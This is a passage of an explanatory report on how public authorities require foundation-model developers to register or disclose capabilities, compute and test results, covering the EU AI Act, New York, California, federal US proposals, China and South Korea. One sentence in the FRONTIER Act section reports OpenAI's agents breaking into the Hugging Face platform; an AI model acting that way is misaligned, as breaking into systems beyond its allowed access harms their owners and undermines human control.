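# Registration of foundation models with public authorities: what developers disclose about capabilities, compute and testing

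## What it means to register a foundation model, and the list proposed in 2023

A foundation model is an AI model trained on very broad data so that it can be adapted to many different tasks, such as the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Several governments now require, or have proposed to require, developers of these models to file information with a public authority: who they are, what the model can do, how much computation went into it, how it performed in tests and where they supply it. Registration is the duty to enter such information in a record that the authority keeps. In June 2023, as part of its work on the EU's AI Act, the European Parliament drew up a full list of what an entry should contain. The list did not become law in that form, but most of its items appear somewhere in the final Act.

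### What developers know about their models

A foundation model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. To train a language model, engineers gather an enormous quantity of text and have the network predict what comes next. After each round of predictions, the training software adjusts the parameters slightly to make the right answer more likely. A large training run uses thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. The resulting model can continue almost any text but makes a poor product, so the developer trains it further, on example answers and on ratings of its own answers, until it follows instructions and refuses certain requests.

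A developer can release a finished model in several ways. It can keep the model on its own servers and let people use it through a chat website or an API, which lets other companies' software send the model questions and receive answers. It can also publish the weights for anyone to download, or build the model into a product. Parliament's amendments, available in full on the EU's legal database EUR-Lex, covered all of these. They defined a foundation model as one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks, and they excluded models built for a narrow set of uses. The final Act uses the term "general-purpose AI model" for much the same thing. Under the definition that accompanies *Annex XI* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, such a model shows significant generality and competently performs a wide range of distinct tasks, regardless of how it reaches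 the market.

Users of a model see little besides its answers. From outside, it is hard to tell which texts the model learned from, how much computation the training took, or what testers got out of it before the developer trained it to refuse. Anyone who downloads the weights can count the parameters, but the weights come with no record of the data or the test results. The developer already has most of this information. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM, 2023) pointed out that companies track computation to price their products, run evaluations to make business decisions, and ought to have a record of their data sources because they must choose them. McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024) complained in *AI Model Registries* that governments, meanwhile, depend on what developers volunteer. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), which scores how much developers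 disclose, advised that a company that thinks a fact is too risky to publish should in many cases still share it with regulators.

### Registration, notification, licensing, publication, request

There are several legal ways to get such facts from a company, and they are easy to confuse because the paperwork can look identical. For example, an invented Toronto company called Larkfield has trained a language model, Larkfield 3, and wants to sell access to it in the European Union.

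If the EU required registration, Larkfield would fill in a form before the launch, with one field for each required item of information. It could then launch without waiting for an official's approval, but it would have to correct the entry whenever the facts changed. Stanford CRFM, which wanted foundation models registered, recommended a structured digital form "with no subsequent approvals". The authority would have an entry for every model within the law's scope, including models from companies its staff had never heard of.

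Under a notification rule, a developer must contact the authority when a specified event occurs. Suppose the law sets a threshold for training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Larkfield would have to notify the authority when its model crossed that threshold or was clearly going to, which might be months before Larkfield 3 had a name or a release date. It would not have to send a notification for a model that stayed below the threshold. The notification would have to show that the condition was met, but would not need to contain much else.

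Under licensing, Larkfield could not lawfully sell until an official approved its application. The application might have the same fields as a registration form, but the official could refuse it or grant it with conditions. McKernon and colleagues, who proposed national registries of AI models, did not want them to include a licensing requirement. They also described older schemes that have both registration and licensing. Under REACH, the EU's regulation on chemicals, a company must register any substance it makes or imports above one tonne a year, and it needs special authorisation as well only for substances of high concern.

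To publish, Larkfield would post a document about the model on its own website. Customers, rivals and journalists could read it, as could officials who happened to look, but no authority would hold a record of it unless someone made one.

The remaining possibility is a file that Larkfield prepares and keeps until an authority requests it. The file can be very detailed, since the company isn't showing it to competitors. Its weakness is that nobody outside the company reads it unless an official asks for it, and to ask, the official has to know that Larkfield 3 exists and have some reason to be curious about it.

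Legislators combine registration with other requirements. The European Parliament's version of the AI Act would have put foundation models in a public database, so registering a model would also have meant publishing its entry. Providers would have had to keep separate technical documentation available to national authorities for ten years after release. (A provider, in EU law, is roughly the company that develops a model and puts it on the market under its own name.) They would not have needed to wait for a licence.

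### The Parliament's list

Parliament adopted its amendments on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* summary. A new Article 28b required providers to register foundation models and set other duties, including on risk, data quality and energy use. Providers would have had to comply before making a model available. The article had no size threshold and no exception for open-source models, so a university spin-off releasing a small model for free would have had the same registration duty as OpenAI.

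The form was Section C of Annex VIII, and its drafting was rough. The heading cited the wrong letter of Article 28b, the one on technical documentation. The item on benchmarks was printed inside item 7 but numbered 8, so the list has two item 8s and one more item than its numbering suggests. Article 60, on the database, specified who enters the data for Sections A and B, but not for Section C. The intention is still clear enough, because the matching recital (recitals are the explanatory paragraphs at the head of an EU law) named foundation models among the things to register.

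The form first asked for the name, address and contact details of the provider, of anyone filing on the provider's behalf, and of the authorised representative, the contact inside the EU whom a foreign provider appoints to deal with authorities. Larkfield, being in Toronto, would need such a representative. The form also asked for the model's trade name and "any additional unambiguous reference" that identified it. The trade name alone would not distinguish versions if Larkfield replaced the model with an improved one and kept the name, and Stanford CRFM noted that some providers did not keep rigorous track of versions. Parliament also added a field for the foundation model's trade name to the form for registering high-risk AI systems, the class of applications that the Act regulates most heavily, such as tools for judging whether a person is creditworthy. With both forms in one database,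 a reader could have looked up Larkfield 3 and found the high-risk products built on it.

Item 5 was a description of the data sources used in development. The wording set no level of detail, so "public web pages and licensed books" might have passed. In December 2023, Stanford CRFM offered the negotiators a reworked version of the list that added a summary of the data, including its size. It expected the data fields to cost companies some money, partly because a developer that names its sources may face legal claims and will want lawyers to review the entry first.

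Item 6 covered more than any other. The provider had to describe the model's capabilities and limitations, the risks it could reasonably foresee, the measures it had taken against them, and the risks that remained, with an explanation of why these "cannot be mitigated". Stanford CRFM changed the last phrase to "are not mitigated". A company may leave a risk alone because no remedy exists, or because the remedy would be expensive or would make the model worse at something customers pay for. A company with the second kind of reason could not have answered truthfully under Parliament's wording, but Stanford's wording would let it give that reason.

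Item 7 covered training resources: the computing power required, the training time, and other relevant information about the model's "size and power". Parliament named no units. Stanford CRFM proposed that developers report computing power in FLOP (floating-point operations, the individual arithmetic steps of training) and report hardware separately as a number of chips of a stated type. It wanted a standards body to settle the method for reporting training time first. It also thought model size didn't belong in this item, and moved it to a field with the kinds of input and output the model handles.

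The stray item 8 asked for the model's performance, "including on public benchmarks or state of the art industry benchmarks". A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule, which allows different models to be tested in the same way. The word "or" would have let Larkfield report whichever kind of benchmark made its model look better, and Stanford CRFM replaced it with "and". The other item 8 called for the results of relevant internal and external testing and "optimisation" of the model. This would cover tests run before release by a company's own staff and tests run for it by outsiders, which can reveal things no benchmark measures. But the text let the provider decide which tests were "relevant" and did not explain what results of optimisation were. Stanford CRFM dropped this item from its list for ordinary models. In its version, only providers of the most influential models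 would have had to report on red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave, to the AI Office, the EU body for AI oversight.

The last items on the list were the Member States where the provider had placed the model on the market, put it into service or made it available, and an optional web address. Placing a model on the market means making it available in the Union for the first time in the course of a commercial activity, whether for money or free. The field is easy to fill in for a machine tool that ships to France and Poland, but Larkfield 3 can be reached through an API from anywhere with an internet connection, so its entry would probably have listed all twenty-seven countries.

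Stanford CRFM assessed each field in its own version of the list and judged the cost of most to be minimal, including those for compute, capabilities and limitations, benchmarks, and Member States. It expected some cost for the data fields and the description of risks and mitigations. These were informal estimates by outsiders that left out the cost of legal staff, and Stanford CRFM said they might be wrong for particular companies. Even so, they suggest that the argument over the list was less about the work of filling it in than about who should have to report and to whom.

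### What became of the list

Through the autumn of 2023, the Council of the EU, which represents the national governments, negotiated with Parliament and the European Commission, the EU's executive. Kohn and van Neerven (2023) describe these talks in *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk?* After a meeting on 24 October, Parliament accepted tiered rules instead of identical rules for every foundation model. A Council draft of 5 November still required registration in the public database, but only for the most powerful models. Four days later, the governments of France, Germany and Italy came out against any binding rules on foundation models. Two European developers, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, feared that regulation would put them further behind American and Chinese competitors. The three governments preferred a code of conduct. Under this code,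 The Decoder reported, developers would write model cards, which are short documents on a model's capabilities and limitations, and there would be no sanctions at first.

On 19 November the Commission offered a compromise that dropped the term "foundation model". It kept the tiers, asked all developers for model cards, and added duties for models with systemic risk, which would at first be identified by computing power. Stanford CRFM published its revised list on 1 December, which still included registration of all commercial foundation models. The negotiators reached an informal deal on 9 December, and the Act appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 12 July 2024, according to European Sources Online.

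The Act still provides for a public database, but the database does not cover foundation models. The European Commission's *Article 71* page describes a database of high-risk AI systems and of systems in the same fields of use that their providers have judged not to be high-risk. Section C on the Commission's *Annex VIII* page is now a form for public bodies that use high-risk systems. The Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions*, on the database's trial site, state that only high-risk systems listed in the Act need to register. The form for high-risk systems also no longer has the field that linked a system to its foundation model. A firm that builds a credit-scoring tool on Larkfield 3 must enter the tool's trade name and purpose, but the form has no field for those of the model.

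For the models themselves, the Act splits the single public entry into separate requirements, including a notification and a public list. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks when its model meets the condition for systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model meets this condition if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The provider can argue in the notification that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate a model that nobody has reported. The Commission must also publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it current, while respecting trade secrets. The Act does not require the list to describe the models.

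Most of the substance went into the technical documentation, a file that the provider keeps up to date and hands to the AI Office or a national authority on request, under the rule on the European Commission's *Article 53* page. Annex XI sets out its minimum contents, with some fields for all general-purpose models and others only for those with systemic risk. Set against the list of 2023, it looks like this:

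| Item on the 2023 list | In the final Act |
|---|---|
| Provider, person filing, representative | No field in Annex XI |
| Trade name | No field in Annex XI |
| Data sources | Kept in Annex XI and much enlarged; a summary of training content must also be public |
| Capabilities and limitations | Moved to the documentation for companies that build on the model |
| Risks, mitigations and unmitigated risks | No matching field in Annex XI |
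| Computing power and training time | Kept in Annex XI for all models |
| Size of the model | Kept, as architecture and number of parameters |
| Benchmark performance | Detailed field on evaluation results, for models with systemic risk only |
| Internal and external tests | Field on adversarial testing, for models with systemic risk only |
| Member States of supply | Dropped; the file gives release date and methods of distribution |
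| Web address | Dropped |

Annex XI keeps the 2023 list's item on training resources almost word for word. It adds energy consumption, known or estimated, and gives the number of floating-point operations as an example of what to report, where the 2023 list specified no unit. It also expands the one-line item on data to cover where the data came from, how the provider obtained, filtered and selected it, how many data points there were, and how the provider checked it for bias.

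The requirements for test results are less clear. Article 53 requires every provider to include the results of the model's evaluation in the file, but the annex details evaluation criteria, metrics and results only for models with systemic risk. Providers of other models therefore have to report results with very little guidance on what to include. For adversarial testing, the annex requires a description of the measures used to conduct it, whereas Parliament had asked for the results.

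Annex XI has no equivalent of the field for explaining unmitigated risks, which is probably the most serious loss from the form. It was the only field that would have required a company to disclose publicly the problems it knew its model had and had not fixed. The loss of the Member States field, which remains for high-risk systems, matters less and has a plausible explanation. Parliament had meant national authorities to police foundation models, and a Polish authority would want to know whether a model was on sale in Poland. Akin Gump's *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models* (2023) reports that in November 2023 the Spanish presidency of the Council proposed that the Commission alone should investigate and enforce certain duties on these models. A single supervisor for the whole Union would have little need to know in which countries a model was supplied.

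How much Larkfield has to do now depends mostly on the size of its training run. If Larkfield 3 took 8 × 10^24 operations, the company sends the Commission nothing at launch. It still has to write its file, give its business customers their documentation and publish the summary of its training content. If it releases the weights under a free and open-source licence, with information on architecture and use, it does not need the file or the customer documentation. The AI Office would have to hear of Larkfield 3 from the press, a customer or a complaint before it could ask for anything. If the run took 2 × 10^25 operations, Larkfield notifies the Commission, which adds the model to its public list unless Larkfield can show that it is an exception. Larkfield keeps the benchmark scores and the account of the data in its file in Toronto until somebody requests them.

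## The laws and proposals that require a filing

The European Parliament proposed a register of every foundation model, but no government has built one. The schemes in place in December 2026 cover different things. The European Commission receives notifications about individual models, but only very large ones. New York is about to register companies, and each company files once, however many models it has. China registers services that the public can use, whatever the size of the model behind them. A developer can therefore have to file with one authority but not another for the same model.

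### The European Union

Developers must notify the Commission if a model has high-impact capabilities, which the AI Act defines by comparison with the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The two-week deadline runs from the day the model meets the condition or the day it becomes known that it will, according to the text of Article 52 published by the European Commission. The second date will usually come first, because developers have to reserve chips for a large training run well in advance. Larkfield might therefore have to notify the Commission while it was still planning its next model.

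The only content Article 52 specifies for the notification is proof that the model meets the condition. The scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office, can prompt the Commission to designate a model by sending it an alert. Once six months have passed since a designation, the provider can ask the Commission to reconsider if it has new and detailed reasons. The wording gives this right to providers whose models the Commission designated, and it is unclear whether the right extends to a provider that notified its own model and failed to persuade the Commission that the model was an exception.

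The provider keeps the technical documentation that Article 53 requires and gives it to the AI Office on request. A provider from outside the EU must also have its authorised representative hold a copy for ten years, so Larkfield's documentation would be held in Europe as well as in Toronto. The exemption for open-source models does not cover those with systemic risk, so their providers must keep the same documentation as companies that sell access.

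Article 55 adds four duties for models with systemic risk. The provider must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing; assess and reduce the systemic risks; protect the model against theft and attack; and report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. Only the last duty requires a filing, and only after an incident. Many of the largest developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have also signed the safety chapter of a voluntary code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025. Signatories promise to send the AI Office a report on each model with systemic risk by about the time it goes on the market, including evaluation results and their reasons for accepting the remaining risks. For these companies, the code comes closer to the 2023 list than the Act does. Meta refused to sign, and companies that do not sign must demonstrate compliance another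 way.

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025 but became enforceable only on 2 August 2026, as Euronews reported in *EU rules on AI models become enforceable* (2026). The Commission can now fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for failing to submit a required notification, ignoring a request for documents or answering one with false information. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

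### New York

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, known as the RAISE Act, creates a true register, but of companies rather than models. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after the legislature agreed to amend it. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she had complained that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amendments, which she signed on 27 March 2026, brought the act closer to California's earlier law. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

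The act applies to frontier models, those trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Only large frontier developers have to register, meaning those whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the preceding calendar year. If Larkfield trained Larkfield 4 with 3 × 10^26 operations and earned $200 million a year, it would be a frontier developer but not a large one. It would have to publish a transparency report on the model and report critical safety incidents, but it would not have to register. The act would not cover Larkfield 3, which was trained with 2 × 10^25 operations, even though the company had to notify the Commission about it.

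The duty to register is in section 1428 of the New York General Business Law, *Large frontier developer disclosure*. Under this section, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid its share of the costs. The requirement works much like a licence, except that the section doesn't provide for an official to examine the model or reject an application, so a company that files a complete and truthful statement and pays can carry on.

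The statement has to give the company's names, its addresses, its main owners and three contact people. A developer must renew it every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially or if "ownership of the frontier model is transferred", but the list of contents doesn't require the developer to name the frontier models it owns. The section also says that the statement must contain "all the information required by the office", which might allow the office to ask for model names or computing power without a new law. A developer might object that the four listed items show what kind of information the legislature had in mind.

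The authority is the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The large frontier developers each pay a proportional share of its costs for administering the act. Few companies are above both thresholds, so each could face a substantial bill, and a company that didn't pay would be in breach even if its statement was in order. The office must publish a list of the developers that have filed, without their contact details.

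DIGIT also receives filings that contain more than the disclosure statement does. Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that every three months large frontier developers must send DIGIT a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining, or having good reason to believe, that one has happened. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must also tell law enforcement or another suitable public safety agency within 24 hours.

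Section 1428 sets a penalty of $1,000 for each day that a company fails to file or fails to correct false information, plus whatever it owes towards the office's costs. A developer that failed to file for the whole of 2027 would owe $365,000 in penalties, while a company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in about $1.4 million a day. The penalties would take almost three years to reach $1 million. Press reports on registration often mention much larger fines. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026), for example, reported that developers had to register by 1 January, with fines of up to $1 million for one violation and $3 million for repeat offences.

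Different bodies enforce the two sets of penalties. DIGIT can impose the daily penalty itself, after notice and a hearing. The $1 million and $3 million figures are the maximum penalties that the state's Attorney General can seek for violations of the act in general, such as leaving an incident unreported or breaking one's own published safety framework. Wiley Rein reads these as covering a failure to file any required document, including the disclosure statement. Section 1428 allows this reading, since its daily penalty comes "in addition to any other penalty or liability" under the act. The press figures are therefore probably right as an upper limit, but misleading as the penalty for a missing form. No court has ruled on the point, because the act isn't yet in force.

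By December 2026 New York had set up most of what it needed to administer and enforce the RAISE Act. Spangler's *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026) reported that the office made its first full-time appointment in September. DIGIT opened its registration portal on 10 November. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) noted that neither the act nor the state's announcement named the companies that had to use it, though Chip Dispatch took OpenAI and Anthropic to be among them. A week later, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

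### California and Illinois

California's law, SB 53, has been in force since 1 January 2026. It uses the same thresholds as New York's law but has no register. A frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified one. A large frontier developer must also publish a safety framework, review it every year, and publish any material change and its justification within 30 days.

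Frontier developers must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's deadline is 72 hours. Large frontier developers also send the California office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, which gives the office something like an informal list of the large companies. A smaller frontier developer that never had an incident would have no reason to contact the office. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large frontier developer that fails to publish or report what the law requires. The law does not require developers to register, so it has no separate penalty for failing to do so.

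Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315 (Future of Privacy Forum, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*), which takes effect at the start of 2027. Chip Dispatch describes its requirements as similar to California's, with the addition of independent compliance audits. It mentions no duty to register, which suggests that Illinois, like California, relies on publication and reports. If so, New York would be the only one of the three states to keep a formal list.

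### Federal rules in the United States

The federal government created a reporting duty for developers before any of these states did. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of 30 October 2023, told the Commerce Department to require reports from companies that were developing, or intended to develop, the most powerful "dual-use" foundation models, meaning those that could pose serious risks to security or public health. Until the department set its own definition, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government demand information from industry for national defence.

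Companies had to report their ongoing and planned training, how they protected it against attack, who owned and possessed the weights, and the results of red-team tests. Anyone who acquired a very large computing cluster had to report its location and total computing power. These requirements went well beyond what New York will collect, and they applied earlier in a model's life, since companies had to report training runs they had only planned. In January 2024 the White House said it had used these powers to make developers report their safety test results to the Commerce Department.

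In September 2024, the department proposed a rule to make this reporting regular. Each quarter, a company would have had to say whether it was carrying out a training run above the threshold or planned one within the next six months. The department would then have sent the company questions to answer within 30 days. Under the Defense Production Act, a wilful refusal could have brought a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. The department never finalized the rule. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and no federal reporting duty has replaced it.

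In early June 2026 Trump signed his own order, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security" (title as given in Khan's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, 2026). *Congress unveils 269 page Great American AI Act* (Your AI Reference, 2026), citing the news site FedScoop, reports that the order set up voluntary federal reviews of frontier models before release. Developers that take part may disclose a good deal to the government, but others can decline without breaking any rule, and those could be the ones an authority would most want to hear from.

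A federal register now depends on Congress. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a broad draft AI law in June 2026 and introduced a narrower bill on frontier models in July. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) copies New York's disclosure statement almost field for field. Companies would file with an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a post the bill would create, and would have to renew the statement every year instead of every two years, as in New York. The Under Secretary would charge fees to cover registration costs and publish a list of the companies that had filed.

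The bill defines a large developer differently from New York's law. A developer would have to register if, over the preceding 36 months, it and its affiliates had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. If Larkfield had spent $1.2 billion over those three years, it would have to register federally because of Larkfield 4, although its revenue is too low for New York's law to apply. An established software company with $2 billion in annual revenue and $700 million in AI spending over three years would be covered by New York's law but not by the bill. The federal test seems better suited to covering young AI companies, which can spend enormous sums on training long before they earn comparable revenue.

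A company would have a year from the bill's enactment to register, or 90 days from first qualifying as large, whichever was later. After that, it could not lawfully develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current statement. The bill counts a company as a frontier developer once it starts training a frontier model, so the 90 days could run out before the model was finished. The Under Secretary could prescribe the form of the statement, but the House bill lacks New York's phrase "all the information required by the office", which makes it harder to argue that officials could add fields about models.

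The Under Secretary would get information about each model in other ways. The developer would publish a transparency report at or before deployment, and would have to send the government the full version if it blacked anything out. It could delay publishing the report on a model deployed in confidence for security reasons, but only if it sent the report to the Under Secretary immediately. Large frontier developers would also file summaries of the risks of internal use, normally every three months. Those with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would need a licensed outside organisation to assess their safety work and report to the Under Secretary at least every six months.

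The penalty for a missing or false statement would be $10,000 a day, ten times New York's. As in New York, there is also a larger penalty. Any frontier developer that violates "this section" faces up to $1 million per violation, with each day counted separately. The registration rules are in the same section, section 4, so read literally, the larger penalty covers a failure to register too. Unlike New York's, the bill's registration penalty isn't expressly in addition to others, so a court might well apply the specific $10,000 penalty instead of the general one. Congress could easily settle this by adding a few words.

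If the bill passed, it might end New York's register. The sponsors' guide, the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), says that states could no longer impose new substantive obligations on developers in frontier AI transparency, auditing or incident reporting. It names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the targets. The effect on a state register that was already running is less clear, because the summary refers to "new" obligations but names existing laws.

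The bill is still a proposal. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the House received it on 23 July 2026 and referred it to two committees, but lists no further step by early September. One of its sponsors, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, had hoped a committee would meet in September to amend and vote on it. He wanted to add language on containing AI systems after OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, as Kelley reported in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (2026). On 19 November, other members announced an outline for separate AI safety legislation in a press release from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The outline was not yet a bill, but it suggests that the House had not settled on one approach.

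### China and South Korea

China has the oldest of these registers and probably the busiest. Since March 2022, companies whose recommendation algorithms can influence public opinion or mobilise people have had to file them with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, within ten working days of starting the service. The filing gives the provider's name, the type of service and algorithm, the field of use and a self-assessment report. Companies must update the filing within ten working days of a change and cancel it within twenty working days of ending the service. Rules that took effect in January 2023 extended the duty to software that generates images, sound, video and text.

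China's measures on generative AI, which took effect in August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in China. Services that can influence public opinion need both a security assessment and an algorithm filing. The measures don't cover a model developed only for the company's own research or only for customers abroad, however large it is. They set no compute threshold, so even a small chatbot may need a filing.

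The Chinese term for the procedure means "filing", but for generative AI it works much like a licence, because in practice the company waits for the outcome before it opens the service to the public. The company submits its application, including test results, to the provincial branch of the regulator, and the application then goes to the national office. A product that only calls a model already on file goes through a simpler local registration. The regulator publishes lists of the services that have completed the procedure. The lists included 302 services by the end of 2024, 238 of them added that year, and 346 by the end of March 2025. More have been added since.

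Products built on a registered model must display the model's name and filing number. This shows Chinese users which model a product uses, a link that the European Parliament wanted in its database but the final AI Act left out. A company that doesn't file an algorithm faces a warning and an order to correct the failure. If it refuses, or the case is serious, the regulator can fine it between 10,000 and 100,000 yuan (at most about $14,000) and suspend updates to its service, which would hurt most companies far more than the fine.

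South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, imposes a narrower duty. It applies to operators of AI systems that were trained with at least 10^26 operations and meet further conditions in the implementing decree. These operators must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life and set up a way of managing safety incidents. Article 32 requires them to submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The filing covers only this safety work, and there is no general register of models. An operator that defies a corrective order can be fined up to 30 million won (roughly $20,000), but the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

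### Which items each scheme collects

In the table below, "filed" means the authority receives the item without asking, and "published" means the developer puts it on its own website. The EU entries cover what the Act requires and leave out the extra reports that signatories of the code of practice send. The June 2026 order has no row because it requires nothing. A row for Illinois would probably match California's.

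Every American scheme in force or before Congress uses training compute to decide who is covered, but none requires developers to report the figure. An entry on New York's list will show that a company has trained at least one model above 10^26 operations, but not which model or how far above the threshold it went. A company could be missing from the list because it stayed below the threshold, because its revenue was too low, or because it miscounted its operations.

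| Scheme | Identity | Capabilities | Compute | Training time | Tests | Place of supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, models with systemic risk | Filed | On request | Filed, as proof of the threshold | On request | On request | Not asked for |
| EU, other general-purpose models | Not asked for | On request | On request | On request | On request | Not asked for |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Filed by large developers | Published in part: intended uses, languages, types of output | Not asked for | Not asked for | Risk assessments published in summary; those on internal use filed | Not asked for |
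| California, SB 53 | Published | Published in part, as in New York | Not asked for | Not asked for | As in New York | Not asked for |
| US Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | Filed | Filed through test results | Filed for computing clusters only | Not asked for | Filed | Not asked for |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Filed by large developers | Published in part, as in New York | Not asked for | Not asked for | Published; full version filed if redacted; those on internal use filed | Not asked for |
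| China, algorithm and generative AI filings | Filed | Filed in part: type of service and field of use | Not asked for in the regulations | Not asked for in the regulations | Filed | Not asked for |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Filed | Not asked for | Not asked for | Not asked for | Filed, as results of risk management | Not asked for |

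## Why an authority would want the information

New York's register and the notifications to the European Commission will tell officials little about the models themselves. Advocates of registration want authorities to know much more about each model. Their argument depends on five claims:

1. Authorities lack information about AI models that they need for their work.
2. Developers have this information, and some of them will not volunteer it.
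3. A standard filing would bring it to the authority.
4. The authority could act on it.
5. The benefits would exceed the costs.

The evidence for the first two claims is fairly good. The other three depend heavily on how a government designs the register and whom it hires to run it.

### The proposals for a national register

Four weeks after Parliament adopted its list, *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023) called for a simpler and more confidential scheme. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, had advised OpenAI on policy since 2018. Tino Cuéllar is a former justice of the California Supreme Court, and Tim O'Reilly is a technology publisher.

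Under their plan, governments would register models near or slightly above the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. Developers would describe each model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities to a secure government office, without handing over the model or the data. It would be illegal to deploy or use an unregistered model. A hospital that wanted to buy access to Larkfield 4 would ask Larkfield for proof of registration before signing a contract. Hadfield compares this to an employer's duty to check that a new worker may legally work in the country in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (2026). Customers would do much of the enforcement, and foreign developers would have to register to sell to them.

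McKernon, Hadfield and colleagues worked out a registration scheme in detail in 2024. Developers would have to register a model if it passed any one of several thresholds: 10^26 operations of training compute, 10^14 tokens of training data (a token is a word or part of a word), or 10^12 parameters active while it runs. The compute threshold would drop to 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on data about dangerous fields, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks, or shown to make work in those fields easier. The group chose numbers that no model released before 2024 had reached.

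| Field | What the developer would report |
|---|---|
| Developer and model | Legal name and structure, address, contacts, model family and version, release status |
| Openness | Licence; whether users can get the weights, training data and source code |
| Size | Total parameters, accurate to within 10%, and average number active in use |
| Training compute | Operations in the first training run and all later training, to within 10% |
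| Training data | Number of tokens, to within 5%, and types of data from a fixed list |
| Architecture | General type, number and kinds of layers, major innovations |
| Hardware | Total capacity of the computing clusters; any cloud provider |
| Security | Measures protecting the weights, data and source code |
| Evaluations | Methods and results of any tests the developer has run |
| Functions | Main purposes in plain language, and other major uses found in development |
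| Monitoring | Which safety indicators the developer tracks after release, and what it does when one looks bad |

McKernon and colleagues at first left out Parliament's item on data sources because they expected developers to resist it strongly enough to delay the whole register. Hadfield's 2026 paper describes a shorter list that includes data sources.

Developers would register a model before releasing it to the public, and would confirm or correct the entry twice a year. An earlier deadline would give officials more time, but the developer wouldn't yet know how capable the finished model was, and officials would receive filings on many experimental models that were never released. Related versions could share an entry. A new version would need a full filing only if it exceeded the family's previous maximum by about 20% in size, compute, data or a dangerous capability, or if it came out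 years later. If Larkfield retrained Larkfield 4 and brought its total from 3 × 10^26 operations to 3.3 × 10^26, it would only add the new version's name to the entry, but at 3.7 × 10^26 it would have to submit a new full filing.

Much of the case for registration rests on precedent. In the United States, laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens must register which ones they hold, who has access and how they keep them secure, and officials follow up with inspections and background checks. The US nuclear regulator keeps a registry of products containing nuclear material that records each one's design, function and limits on use. Drug companies must register a new drug before clinical trials begin, and pesticide makers must register before they start manufacturing. According to McKernon and colleagues, the common principle is that registration comes before a product can harm the public.

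These examples show that registration is an ordinary requirement for a risky industry, but not that a filing about an AI model would be as useful as one about a pathogen. Hadfield herself points out that researchers can buy a car or a medical device, take it apart, and use established science to predict how it will perform. Nobody has a comparable science of AI models, and most researchers lack the equipment to reproduce the largest ones.

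Hadfield also wrote in February 2026 that the United States had no registration regime specifically for AI. New York has since opened a portal for registering AI companies, but the country still has no registration regime for models.

### What developers disclose on their own

The day after Parliament's vote, Stanford researchers published a test of how much companies were already disclosing. Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2023), in *Do Foundation Model Providers Comply with the Draft EU AI Act?*, identified 22 requirements for foundation models in Parliament's text and used the 12 they could judge from public information. Two of the researchers independently graded ten providers from 0 to 4 on each requirement, for a maximum score of 48. Their grades agreed fairly well (Cohen's kappa was 0.74, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance), and the whole group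 settled the differences.

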